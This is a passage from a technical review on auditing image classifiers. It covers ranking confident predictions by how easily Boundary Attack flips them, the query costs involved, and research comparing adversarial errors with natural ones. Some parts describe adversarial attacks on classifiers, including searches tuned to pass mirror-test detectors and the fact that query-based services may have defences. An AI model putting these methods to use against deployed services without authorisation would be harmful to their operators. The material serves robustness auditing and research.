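2. Flip each prediction with Boundary Attack, which needs only labels, and record the mean change per pixel.
3. Plot the change against confidence for all the images and fit a smooth curve, *F*, through the points.
4. Show the oracle the original images, starting with the one that lies furthest below the curve.

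The invented figures below show how the ranking works.

| Picture | Confidence | Change needed | Change expected | Adversarial distance | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.020 | −0.014 | First |
| B | 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.030 | −0.012 | Second |
| C | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.006 | −0.002 | Third |
| D | 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.020 | +0.004 | Last |

Picture C needs the smallest change, but a small change is normal at its low confidence. Picture B needs three times as much change as A and still ranks second, because predictions at 0.99 are usually much harder to flip. The paper's plotted example fits the curve to the logarithm of the change, which means comparing pictures by the ratio of actual to expected change. A flips at 30% of the expected change and B at 60%.

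The flip may correct an error instead of causing one, and with two classes, flipping a wrong prediction always corrects it. This doesn't affect the method, which uses the altered picture only to measure the perturbation distance and then discards it. The oracle sees the original, so there is no need to show that the alteration preserved the true label.

Bennette and colleagues suggest that an easily flipped prediction is suspect because the classifier sometimes bases high confidence on a pattern that predicts the label but breaks under slight changes, while the image also contains more robust evidence for the other label. A small change removes the brittle pattern, and the prediction then depends on the more robust evidence. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a dog as a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand in the picture. After a slight alteration it labelled the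 image "dog", and the region that mattered most was now the dog's dark nose. They identified these regions with LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image a prediction depends on. The paper illustrates the idea with three such cases, which are too few to establish it.

The idea also implies that Adversarial Distance would miss errors where the classifier hasn't learned the right features. If a classifier went by colour alone, a white dog would give it no evidence for "dog". Flipping the prediction would require darkening much of the picture, so the error would look as robust as a correct answer. The method should work best on errors where the classifier has learned the right features but something else outweighs them.

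### Tests on images

Bennette and colleagues trained one small network for each data set and planted a different fault in each network. The networks had eight convolutional layers and three linear layers.

| Data | Planted fault | Critical class | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle13, cats and dogs | No black cats in the training data | Cat | 81% | 81% |
| CelebA, faces | Trained on colour pictures, tested on greyscale | Male | 98% | 81% |
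| UT-Zap50K, footwear | Overfitted, with 75 passes through the data where 25 would do | Not shoe | 98% | 94% |

They calibrated each network by temperature scaling on validation images. In each of 1,000 runs per data set, they then drew 2,000 test images with confident predictions of the critical class and gave every search method 50 labels.

Adversarial Distance had the highest average SDR on all three. On the cats and dogs, its SDR was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50, while random sampling, least-confident-first, the bandit and the coverage search all stayed near 1. The network was close to calibrated on this data, so general overconfidence can't explain the gap. The most informative comparison is with random sampling, which picked predictions of similar confidence but found fewer errors. Least-confident-first and the coverage search found even more errors than Adversarial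 Distance, but only about as many as expected from the lower confidence of the predictions they picked.

On the greyscale faces, the other methods also reached an SDR of nearly 2. The network was overconfident across those pictures, so even a random sample contained about twice the expected number of errors. An SDR above 1 is therefore a sign of a good search only if a random sample from the same predictions has a lower SDR. If a search has an SDR of 3 and random sampling has an SDR of 2, the search has improved the yield by half.

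The errors on the cat and dog pictures were mostly dogs with light fur or dogs against a light background, and LIME usually identified light regions as the reason for the label "cat". This fits the planted fault, though indirectly, since the training data had no black cats. The most obvious errors from that gap would be black cats labelled "dog", which a search restricted to pictures labelled "cat" could not find. An auditor who suspects a particular gap in the training data should consider which wrong label it would produce before choosing a critical class.

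The yield fell quickly. If the confidence of the chosen pictures stayed about the same, an SDR of 4 after 20 labels and 2.2 after 50 would mean that labels 21 to 50 found errors at only the expected rate. (The first 20 labels would have found 4 × 20 = 80 times the errors expected per label, and all 50 would have found 2.2 × 50 = 110 times, which leaves 30 for the last 30 labels.) Bennette and colleagues acknowledge the decline and suggest using Adversarial Distance to find the first errors, then passing these to a method that learns where errors occur. The regression search of Maurer and Bennette, which needs an error to start, is a natural candidate.

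The 1,000 runs make the averages look more reliable than they are. Every run on a data set used the same trained network and drew from the same test images, so the runs measure how the results vary with the choice of test images, but not how they would vary with another network or fault. Three networks are a small basis for a general claim, and the researchers had planted the faults in all three.

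### Beyond images

Boundary Attack works on images, so applying the idea to other data needed another way to flip predictions. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) used a small neural network as a surrogate for the classifier. They generated 50,000 artificial points spread evenly over the range of each feature, queried the classifier for its confidence on each point, and trained the network to reproduce those confidences. To flip the prediction for a real item, the method moves all the item's features a small step in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient, checks the real classifier's label, and repeats until the label changes. The rest of the search is the same.

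The classifiers were support vector machines, an older kind of model that separates classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin. Researchers again biased the training data. In each of 100 runs, they drew 250 items and labelled 50 of them.

On sentences about films, each described by ten numbers, the method's SDR stayed very near 1, while the other methods' SDRs fell below 1. Bennette and colleagues conclude in their 2021 paper that this classifier is well behaved for the critical class, and its reliability diagram showed hardly any overconfidence. Accuracy fell from 98% in training to 81% in testing, but the confidence scores were, on average, low enough to reflect the errors. An SDR near 1 could mean either that the classifier has no hidden pockets of error or that the search missed them. A reliability diagram can't distinguish between the two because it averages over all predictions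 at a given confidence, so underconfident predictions can offset a pocket of errors.

On speech sounds, the SDR quickly reached about 2 and stayed there, while the regression search started slowly and eventually caught up. On yeast proteins, every method scored above 1 because the classifier was badly overconfident when its confidence was highest. Adversarial Distance had a clear early lead before its SDR declined. The yeast test set had only 490 items, so every sample of 250 must have contained more than half of the eligible ones, and the 100 runs were close to repeats of a single test.

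The surrogate copied the classifier with an *R²* of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) on both the yeast data, which had two features, and the speech data, which had six. With ten features, *R²* was 0.86. Bennette and colleagues expect their surrogate to get worse as the number of features grows, and recommend using an attack designed for the type of data instead. They did not test classifiers defended against adversarial attacks.

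### Does distance add anything to confidence?

Adversarial Distance is useful only if, among equally confident predictions, those that flip more easily are wrong more often. With two classes, equally confident predictions have the same logit gap, so Adversarial Distance selects those whose logits change unusually much when the input changes slightly.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives bounds relating confidence to distance from the decision boundary for one vision transformer, with distance measured in the model's internal feature space instead of pixels. Any input at least 5.07 from the boundary has a confidence of at least 0.9, and the paper's formula implies that an input with 0.9 confidence is at least 2.27 away. The bounds therefore allow predictions at exactly 0.9 to differ in distance by a factor of about two. Distance in pixels also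 depends on how strongly each picture's features respond to changes in its pixels.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested distance as a predictor of error. For one ResNet-18, the median correct prediction flipped at an l-infinity change of 0.00089 and the median wrong one at 0.00017. That sounds decisive, but wrong predictions also tend to have lower confidence, and low-confidence inputs lie closer to the boundary anyway. A fairer test ranks all predictions by distance and again by confidence, and asks how often each ranking places a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. These are the results for networks trained with the paper's own method, which pushes correct predictions away from the boundary and pulls wrong ones towards it:

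| Network and data | Ranked by distance | Ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.847 | 0.868 |

Distance did better on small images with ten classes and worse on photographs with 1,000. Neither result establishes whether distance helps find confident errors, because Yan and Weng did not compare predictions at equal confidence. They also used the network's gradient to choose the direction of the change, which someone with only query access can't do.

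Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, did hold confidence fixed, with a different kind of change. They altered each image in six mild ways (a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, faint blur and JPEG compression) and recorded how often the label survived. This takes seven queries per image and no search. They also prove a simple limit. If a change flips the label, then

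$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where γ is the logit gap on the original image and Δ lists how far the change moved each logit. A flip thus depends on the gap, which the classifier's own output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Testing for flips can help to identify errors only if the logits of wrong predictions move differently from those of right predictions with the same output.

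On ordinary test images, the perturbation measures barely separated right from wrong predictions. At equal logit gaps, the movement scored 0.515 on the scale used in the table, where 0.5 is guessing. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 per run with some 15 errors, the share of labels that stayed the same under perturbation scored 0.508, while the logit gap alone scored 0.773. On this data, an auditor ranking confident predictions by their likelihood of error would have done better to sort them by the scores they already had.

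This weakens the reasoning behind Adversarial Distance, which measures something close to movement at a fixed gap, but doesn't refute it. The six fixed changes may miss the direction in which a prediction is fragile, whereas Adversarial Distance searches for that direction. Most confident predictions also survive all six changes, which leaves few distinct values to rank them by, while distance varies continuously. Kalita and Singh also found that stability did add information when something had made the confidence scores misleading, as with noisy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. The 2020 experiments may be a similar case, because they showed greyscale faces to a network trained on colour. However, the gain under noise did not carry over to other kinds of shift, so an auditor can't count on it for the shift affecting a given service.

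The same paper has clear examples of errors that small changes do not expose. A ResNet-18 classified 63% of retinal scans correctly but kept its label through 91% of the changes, so many of its wrong predictions must have been stable. Six other networks gave similar results. This was partly because disease rates differed greatly between the training and test scans. Under such conditions, a stable prediction is no safer than a fragile one, so an auditor should reserve some labels for predictions that Adversarial Distance ranks last.

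### What the search costs

The published comparisons count labels but not queries. Random sampling, the bandit and the coverage search need one query per image, or 2,000 for the image experiments. Bennette and colleagues don't report how many queries Boundary Attack used. Debenedetti and colleagues reported a median of 4,555 queries per image, though for a much larger network and a fixed stopping distance. At that rate, 2,000 images would need about 9.1 million queries. These would cost about $9,100 at $1 per 1,000 queries and take about six days at the speed measured for Google's service, running 20 queries at a time.

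Suppose the chosen predictions have an average confidence of 0.9. We would then expect two errors among 20 predictions, and an SDR of 4 means the search finds eight. Finding eight by randomly sampling similar predictions from a calibrated classifier would take about 80 labels. The search therefore saves 60 labels, at a cost of roughly $150 per label saved. That could be worth paying when a panel of radiologists provides the labels, but hardly when the task is telling cats from dogs, which anyone can do.

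Cheaper distance measurements might be enough. Yan and Weng compared five ways of estimating distance on CIFAR-10, and the scores ranged only from 0.957 to 0.965, although the fastest method processed images over 130 times as quickly as the slowest. If rough distances are also good enough here, RayS is an obvious replacement for Boundary Attack. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, except those already at the limit, so its distance is also the mean change. Debenedetti and colleagues report a median of 328 queries per image. At that rate, 2,000 images would take about 656,000 queries, or $11 for each label saved. Using RayS this way would need testing first, because the curve and the ranking could be different.

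The flips need only labels, but the curve needs unaltered confidence scores. On a live service, a defence such as Random Logit Scaling would scatter the points at random along the confidence axis. Millions of near-duplicate queries would also set off any detector that stores past queries. Calibration is difficult too, because temperature scaling needs labelled data. Bennette and colleagues had a validation set for each network, but the auditor in this task starts with no labels and would have to use some of the budget to get them.

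Before trusting the ranking, an auditor can split the labels between the inputs with the lowest adversarial distances and a random sample matched for confidence, without telling the oracle which group each input came from. With only 25 labels in each half and an average confidence of 0.9, a calibrated classifier would still produce five or more errors in a given half about one time in ten, so five errors against two or three would not prove that distance had helped. The errors can still suggest what to test next. If several of them are light-furred dogs, the auditor can collect more images of light-furred dogs and measure the error rate on those.

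## How adversarial errors differ from natural errors

Adversarial Distance assumes that a prediction that flips easily is more likely to be wrong already. This assumption links adversarial errors to natural ones, but photographs are poorly suited to testing it because nobody can say exactly where one class of photograph ends and another begins, or whether a camera could have produced a given altered photograph.

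### A task with exact labels

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided both problems with Squiggles, a set of 60-by-60-pixel drawings that each show one curve. The task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 random numbers and computes the true label from the geometry. Changing the numbers slightly gives a slightly different curve, which the program can label too.

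A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these drawings, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet's training set, classified 98.75% of the test drawings correctly. The same network reached only 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 drawings, so the task is harder than the 98.75% accuracy makes it look.

Kindermans and Staats measured how difficult a drawing was by changing its numbers until the true label flipped and recording the size of the change. They took the direction of the change from a second network, trained on curves from a different generator, so that the measurement would be less likely to repeat the first network's mistakes. The smallest change they tried barely affects how a drawing looks, but it flipped the true label of 53% of the drawings that the first network had misclassified, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. Given the first network's error rate of 1.25%, these figures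 imply that it misclassified roughly one in ten of the drawings whose true label flipped under this change and one in 160 of the rest.

Kindermans and Staats then attacked the pixels with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the perturbation budget. With an l2 budget of 0.15, which keeps the change very hard to see, accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. Easy drawings were as vulnerable as hard ones. The misclassified drawings were no closer to the true class boundary than ordinary drawings, and many had a large, obvious loop.

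The next attack changed the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, so every altered input was a curve that the generator could have drawn. The program then recomputed the true label. The most damaging of nine attack sizes left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger attacks did less harm because they often changed the true label too, or made the curve easier to classify. The loss in accuracy was about 5% of the loss from the pixel attack. The errors were closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings were, but not as close as the natural errors.

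Kindermans and Staats conclude that the pixel attack succeeds by leaving the *data manifold*, the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. To test this, they trained another network on drawings with random noise added to the pixels (standard deviation 0.08), so that it became familiar with inputs close to each drawing. Under the same pixel attack, this network was still 92.84% accurate, and its remaining errors were again mostly on difficult drawings. The label "difficult" is based on the measured distances and on example drawings, since the study had no human participants.

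All these attacks used gradients, but the errors exist whether or not a tester can compute one, so a query search could in principle find them. It would probably leave the data manifold too, because Square Attack's coloured squares and HopSkipJump's noise don't look like anything a camera produces. The 12.86% figure does not apply to query searches, because they usually find fewer errors for the same effort and changes this small may be lost when the image is saved. Spread evenly over 3,600 pixels, an l2 norm of 0.15 is about 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one level of an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

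The confined attack may be easier to reproduce with queries. An auditor who can render test scenes from a few settings, such as lighting and camera angle, could search over those settings and know the true label of every scene. Nobody has a generator for real photographs as exact as the one for Squiggles.

The noise defence also depends on a lot of data and few pixels. With drawings of 120 by 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack of the same strength per pixel. Noise training had helped much less in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats expect that classifiers would still make adversarial errors even with a larger and cleaner ImageNet.

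### Errors in random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue that adversarial and natural errors share a cause. The natural errors they study are mistakes on images with random noise, similar to the grain in a photograph taken in dim light.

The argument starts with a classifier whose decision boundary is flat. Let *d* be the l2 distance from a correctly classified image to the boundary, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's *n* values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however large *n* is. The classifier errs when it exceeds *d*, so the error rate μ is

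$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. For an error rate of 1%, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away.

Random noise with standard deviation σ has a typical l2 norm of σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of values in the image. For a colour image 224 pixels square, *n* is 150,528, so with σ = 0.1 the norm is about 39. The classifier labels 99 of 100 noisy copies correctly at that distance, yet there is an error 167 times closer, at about 0.23. Random noise is spread over all 150,528 directions, while a search can put all of its change into the one direction that leads to the error. If the image had only three values, the typical noise norm would be 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther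 away than the noise.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when the search allowed any wrong label, PGD found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

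For images that are already noisy, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away errors can be, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum. To raise that median to 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a developer would have to cut the error rate in noise to about 1 in 3.5 million. If the classifier still fails on 1% of noisy images, no defence can keep errors far from most of them.

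The Squiggles results are compatible with the argument of Ford and colleagues. The natural errors in Squiggles occurred on clean drawings, and most adversarial errors had little to do with them. Training on noise then removed most of the adversarial errors, as the argument would predict. There is good evidence that adversarial errors and errors in noise share a cause, but neither study shows that mistakes on clean, realistic inputs share it too.

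The formula also gives an auditor a quick first estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 noisy copies of an image with σ = 0.1 and the service mislabels ten. If the boundary is roughly flat, an error lies about 0.23 from the image. If the service mislabels none, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%, and the distance is probably more than 0.27. This method needs only labels, and rounding pixel values does not remove noise of 25 levels per pixel. The auditor still has to run a search to find the nearby error itself.

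### Non-robust features and bugs

The geometry doesn't explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that the alterations change patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ within the budget:

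$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, but a small change can reverse it.

To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
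2. Alter the image slightly, using gradients, until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%. Ordinary training gave 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively. Almost nothing except the alterations linked the training images to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the labelled classes. In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would fail the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

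On this account, the patterns that cause adversarial errors also produce many correct predictions. They could also cause natural errors, if an unaltered photograph of a dog contains a pattern that usually goes with cats. Bennette and colleagues give a similar explanation of Adversarial Distance, in which a brittle pattern outweighs better evidence.

Other researchers have narrowed the claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint traces of robust features in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural ones, because useful features should also be enough for a network to learn good general representations.

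Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial errors that seem to contain no useful features. His search altered images to make one CIFAR-10 network give a wrong label while ten similar networks kept giving the right one. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the errors carried over to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images with their wrong labels got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% when the training images came from PGD.

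Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after the network memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could flip its prediction on almost any test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Mislabelled training data can therefore create adversarial errors even in a task without brittle patterns.

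In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never claimed that features explain every adversarial error. They add that the errors Nakkiran constructed do not transfer between networks and that a new network learns nothing from training on them, which supports the link they drew between transfer and features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each type is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after an image was altered for the original network. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug in one network, while a value near 1 means that the copies' output also shifts to the other class.

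The share of successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.10 depended strongly on the perturbation budget. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 64.3% at an l-infinity budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, it was still 36.6% at 8/255, so a network's defences also affect which type of error a search finds.

Many query searches use a budget of 0.05, which is larger than 8/255 (about 0.031). This suggests that their errors on ordinary networks could also be mostly feature-based, but Crawford and colleagues tested only gradient attacks, and a query search may follow a different path. In Wang and Cullina's tests, HopSkipJump's altered pictures rarely fooled other networks. The pictures may have relied on bugs, or they may only have been too close to the boundary to transfer. An auditor can check by sending each error to a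 few public models for the same task. An error that also appears there is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

### Separating errors by confidence

Natural errors tend to have lower confidence than correct predictions, but their confidence is still often high. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured both patterns in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The separation score is the chance that a random correct prediction ranks above a random error, so guessing would score 0.5.

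| Data | Error rate | Average confidence of errors | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, small images | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, small images | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

The errors on digits averaged 86% confidence, but confidence still separated them very well from correct predictions, because nearly all of those scored higher. An auditor therefore needs to know a classifier's typical confidence before interpreting a score of 86%. Confidence can separate errors less well when only confident predictions are compared, as in Kalita and Singh's tests.

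The confidence of an adversarial error depends on when the search stops. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that altered images left at about 50% confidence are easy to spot, because clean images usually score higher. When they required altered CIFAR-10 images to have class probabilities about as concentrated as those of clean images, the average l2 change rose from 0.43 to 1.38, and 17% of attempts failed. Under the strictest requirement, the average change was 2.82 and 30% failed.

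Searches like Boundary Attack bias any comparison between adversarial and natural errors because they end at the decision boundary. The errors they find will have low confidence, revert to the correct label after a slight change to the input, and probably transfer badly to other classifiers, whatever the weaknesses of the one being tested. Natural errors have no such stopping rule, so if a study finds that adversarial errors are less confident and less stable, the difference may only reflect where the search stopped. A fairer comparison would continue the search past the boundary, as described earlier for confident errors, and match each adversarial error with natural errors of similar confidence.

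### Separating errors by stability

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested whether errors are less stable than correct predictions when someone mirrors, zooms or brightens the image. Their simplest test sends the image and its mirror image, and compares the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

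$$D = \sum_k f_k(x)\,\ln\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(t(x))}$$

Here *t(x)* is the mirrored image. If the original and mirrored images both get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *D* is 0. If the mirrored image gets 0.5 and 0.5 instead, *D* is 0.37. The test takes two queries but needs the scores for all classes. For natural errors, Bahat and colleagues also trained a small network to predict mistakes from the logits of the original image and five transformed versions. The table gives separation scores for natural errors. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

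| Data | Confidence | Mirror test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The mirror test was hardly better than confidence at finding natural errors, and slightly worse on STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers fine-tuned with adversarial training. The trained detector did better, but an auditor would need known errors to train it.

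Adversarial errors were much easier to identify than natural ones. For untargeted changes made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the mirror test scored 0.966 on ImageNet and 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks. It still worked when the attack aimed for higher confidence. On ImageNet, raising the required margin κ from 0 to 8 barely increased the change to the image but made confidence a much worse detector, while the mirror test's score stayed close to 1. On CIFAR-10, larger margins eventually made confidence no better than guessing, or worse. The instability in these tests therefore did not arise only because the attack stopped at the decision boundary.

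Crawford and colleagues found adversarial errors that were very stable. They created the errors using PGD with a budget of 16/255, then applied random mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and colour changes. The wrong label remained 95.1% of the time. When they used Nakkiran's method to create errors that did not transfer, the wrong label remained only 3.9% of the time and the right one returned 85.7% of the time.

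The size of the change may explain the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works, which would favour bugs, while PGD at 16/255 allows changes large enough to alter features. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different networks and tests, and Bahat and colleagues report that their method also detected PGD easily.

An attacker can also search for stable errors. When Bahat and colleagues added the mirror test to the attack's objective, every targeted attack on ImageNet passed it, and the average change to the image only about doubled. Lowering the test's softmax temperature to 0.12 cut the success rate to 53% and made the average change ten times as large as in attacks that ignored the test. Some searches therefore typically find unstable errors, but adversarial errors need not be unstable.

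An auditor can run a simple version of this test using only the labels the service returns. For each altered image that the service misclassified, the auditor submits a mirrored copy and a slightly zoomed copy. An error that disappears in both copies depends on a precise arrangement of pixels. An error that persists is more likely to reflect a weakness that unaltered images could trigger, though the auditor would still have to find such images to confirm this.

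### Confident errors on unaltered photographs

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get badly wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that mistakes would be glaring, and downloaded photographs of them from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They then removed any photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. Finally, they limited how often any one confusion could appear, then picked clear images by hand.

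A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, while graduate students classified about 90% correctly. The errors transferred to other models. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, also scored around 2%, and the best vision transformer in the study scored 28.2%. Human difficulty can't explain these failures, whereas more than half of the natural errors in Squiggles were close calls. The training data may account for much of the difference. The Squiggles network had seen 66 million examples from the same source as its test drawings, whereas ImageNet-A is very unlike ImageNet.

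The researchers searched for failures, so the 2% does not measure how often a classifier fails in use. The first filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs (11%), and the final selection has 80. The filter sets no minimum confidence for the wrong label, so a photograph can pass when the network splits its probability among several wrong classes. An auditor who uses ImageNet-A to look for confident errors should therefore apply a confidence threshold to each prediction.

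Hendrycks and colleagues describe several recurring causes of these errors, including reliance on colour and on backgrounds. Snow, for example, can lead to the label "shovel". Natural errors can also be unstable under small changes, as adversarial errors are. A classifier's label for a swimming alligator changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" in different frames. Adversarial training did not help with these photographs. An adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, which suggests that resistance to small pixel changes doesn't fix the weaknesses behind ImageNet-A.

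The wrong labels differ too. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that untargeted attacks mostly change the predicted class to a related one, such as from one dog breed to another. A person might make that mistake on the original photograph. An audit report should therefore list the incorrect label the classifier assigned in each error, because a count alone doesn't distinguish confusing two terriers from labelling a cat "candle".

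Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, attribute most ImageNet-A errors to surface patterns. They found that over 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the one a network mainly associates with the true class. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because the method identifies a photograph's texture by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its outputs for pictures of pure textures. A photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore tend to count as having a honeycomb-like texture, whatever caused the mistake. Human judges agreed with the method on 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A network also classified more than 25,000 pictures of textures as objects with over 96% confidence, which is firmer evidence.

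Newer models still misclassify photographs in ImageNet-A, but they are less prone to overconfidence on them than older models. Hekler and colleagues found that older networks became extremely overconfident on this dataset, while the calibration error of newer ones stayed about the same as on ordinary images. ConvNeXt remained underconfident.

The confidence that models state in words or numbers has also become better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models in a June 2026 test were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. But one of the three best models in June judged a generated portrait to be real with a stated confidence of 95.

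Some apparent natural errors are mistakes in the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet's validation images against a careful relabelling. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, 61% had a wrong label and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. Across all the validation images, 11.1% had a wrong label. This problem seems not to affect ImageNet-A, probably because people checked its photographs by hand. Based on one annotator's labels, an estimated 10% of its images are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%).

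Wrong labels inflate the count of natural errors more than the count of adversarial ones. A correct prediction on a mislabeled image is recorded as a natural error, but an adversarial search normally starts from an image whose prediction matches its label, which screens out most wrong labels. An auditor should therefore have the oracle recheck every confident natural error, preferably by showing it the image with both labels and without saying which one came from the classifier.

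## Whether the errors found predict ordinary failures in use

In most deployments, nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Doctors send it scans for diagnosis, and shops send it product photographs to be sorted. An auditor working for these users might hope that adversarial errors predict ordinary failures in one of three ways. A classifier with more adversarial errors than another might also fail more often in use. Adversarial and ordinary errors might share causes. Or the number of adversarial errors found might indicate how often ordinary errors happen. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

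### Resistance to attacks and accuracy on new photographs

The inputs a classifier receives in use often differ from its training data in ways nobody planned, which researchers call *natural distribution shift*. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether classifiers that resist attacks also cope better with such shifts. Some conditions used altered images, including images attacked with PGD, and others used only unaltered photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

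Comparing accuracy on the new photographs is not enough, because a model that is better on ordinary test images tends to be better on everything else too. Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy under the shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_1(f)\bigr)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set and acc<sub>2</sub> its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β comes from a line fitted through 78 models that had no special robustness training. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the new photographs, and those with 90% score 79%. A model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of +7 points (75 − 68). One that scores 90% and 76% has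 −3 (76 − 79), even though it is slightly more accurate on the new photographs than the first model.

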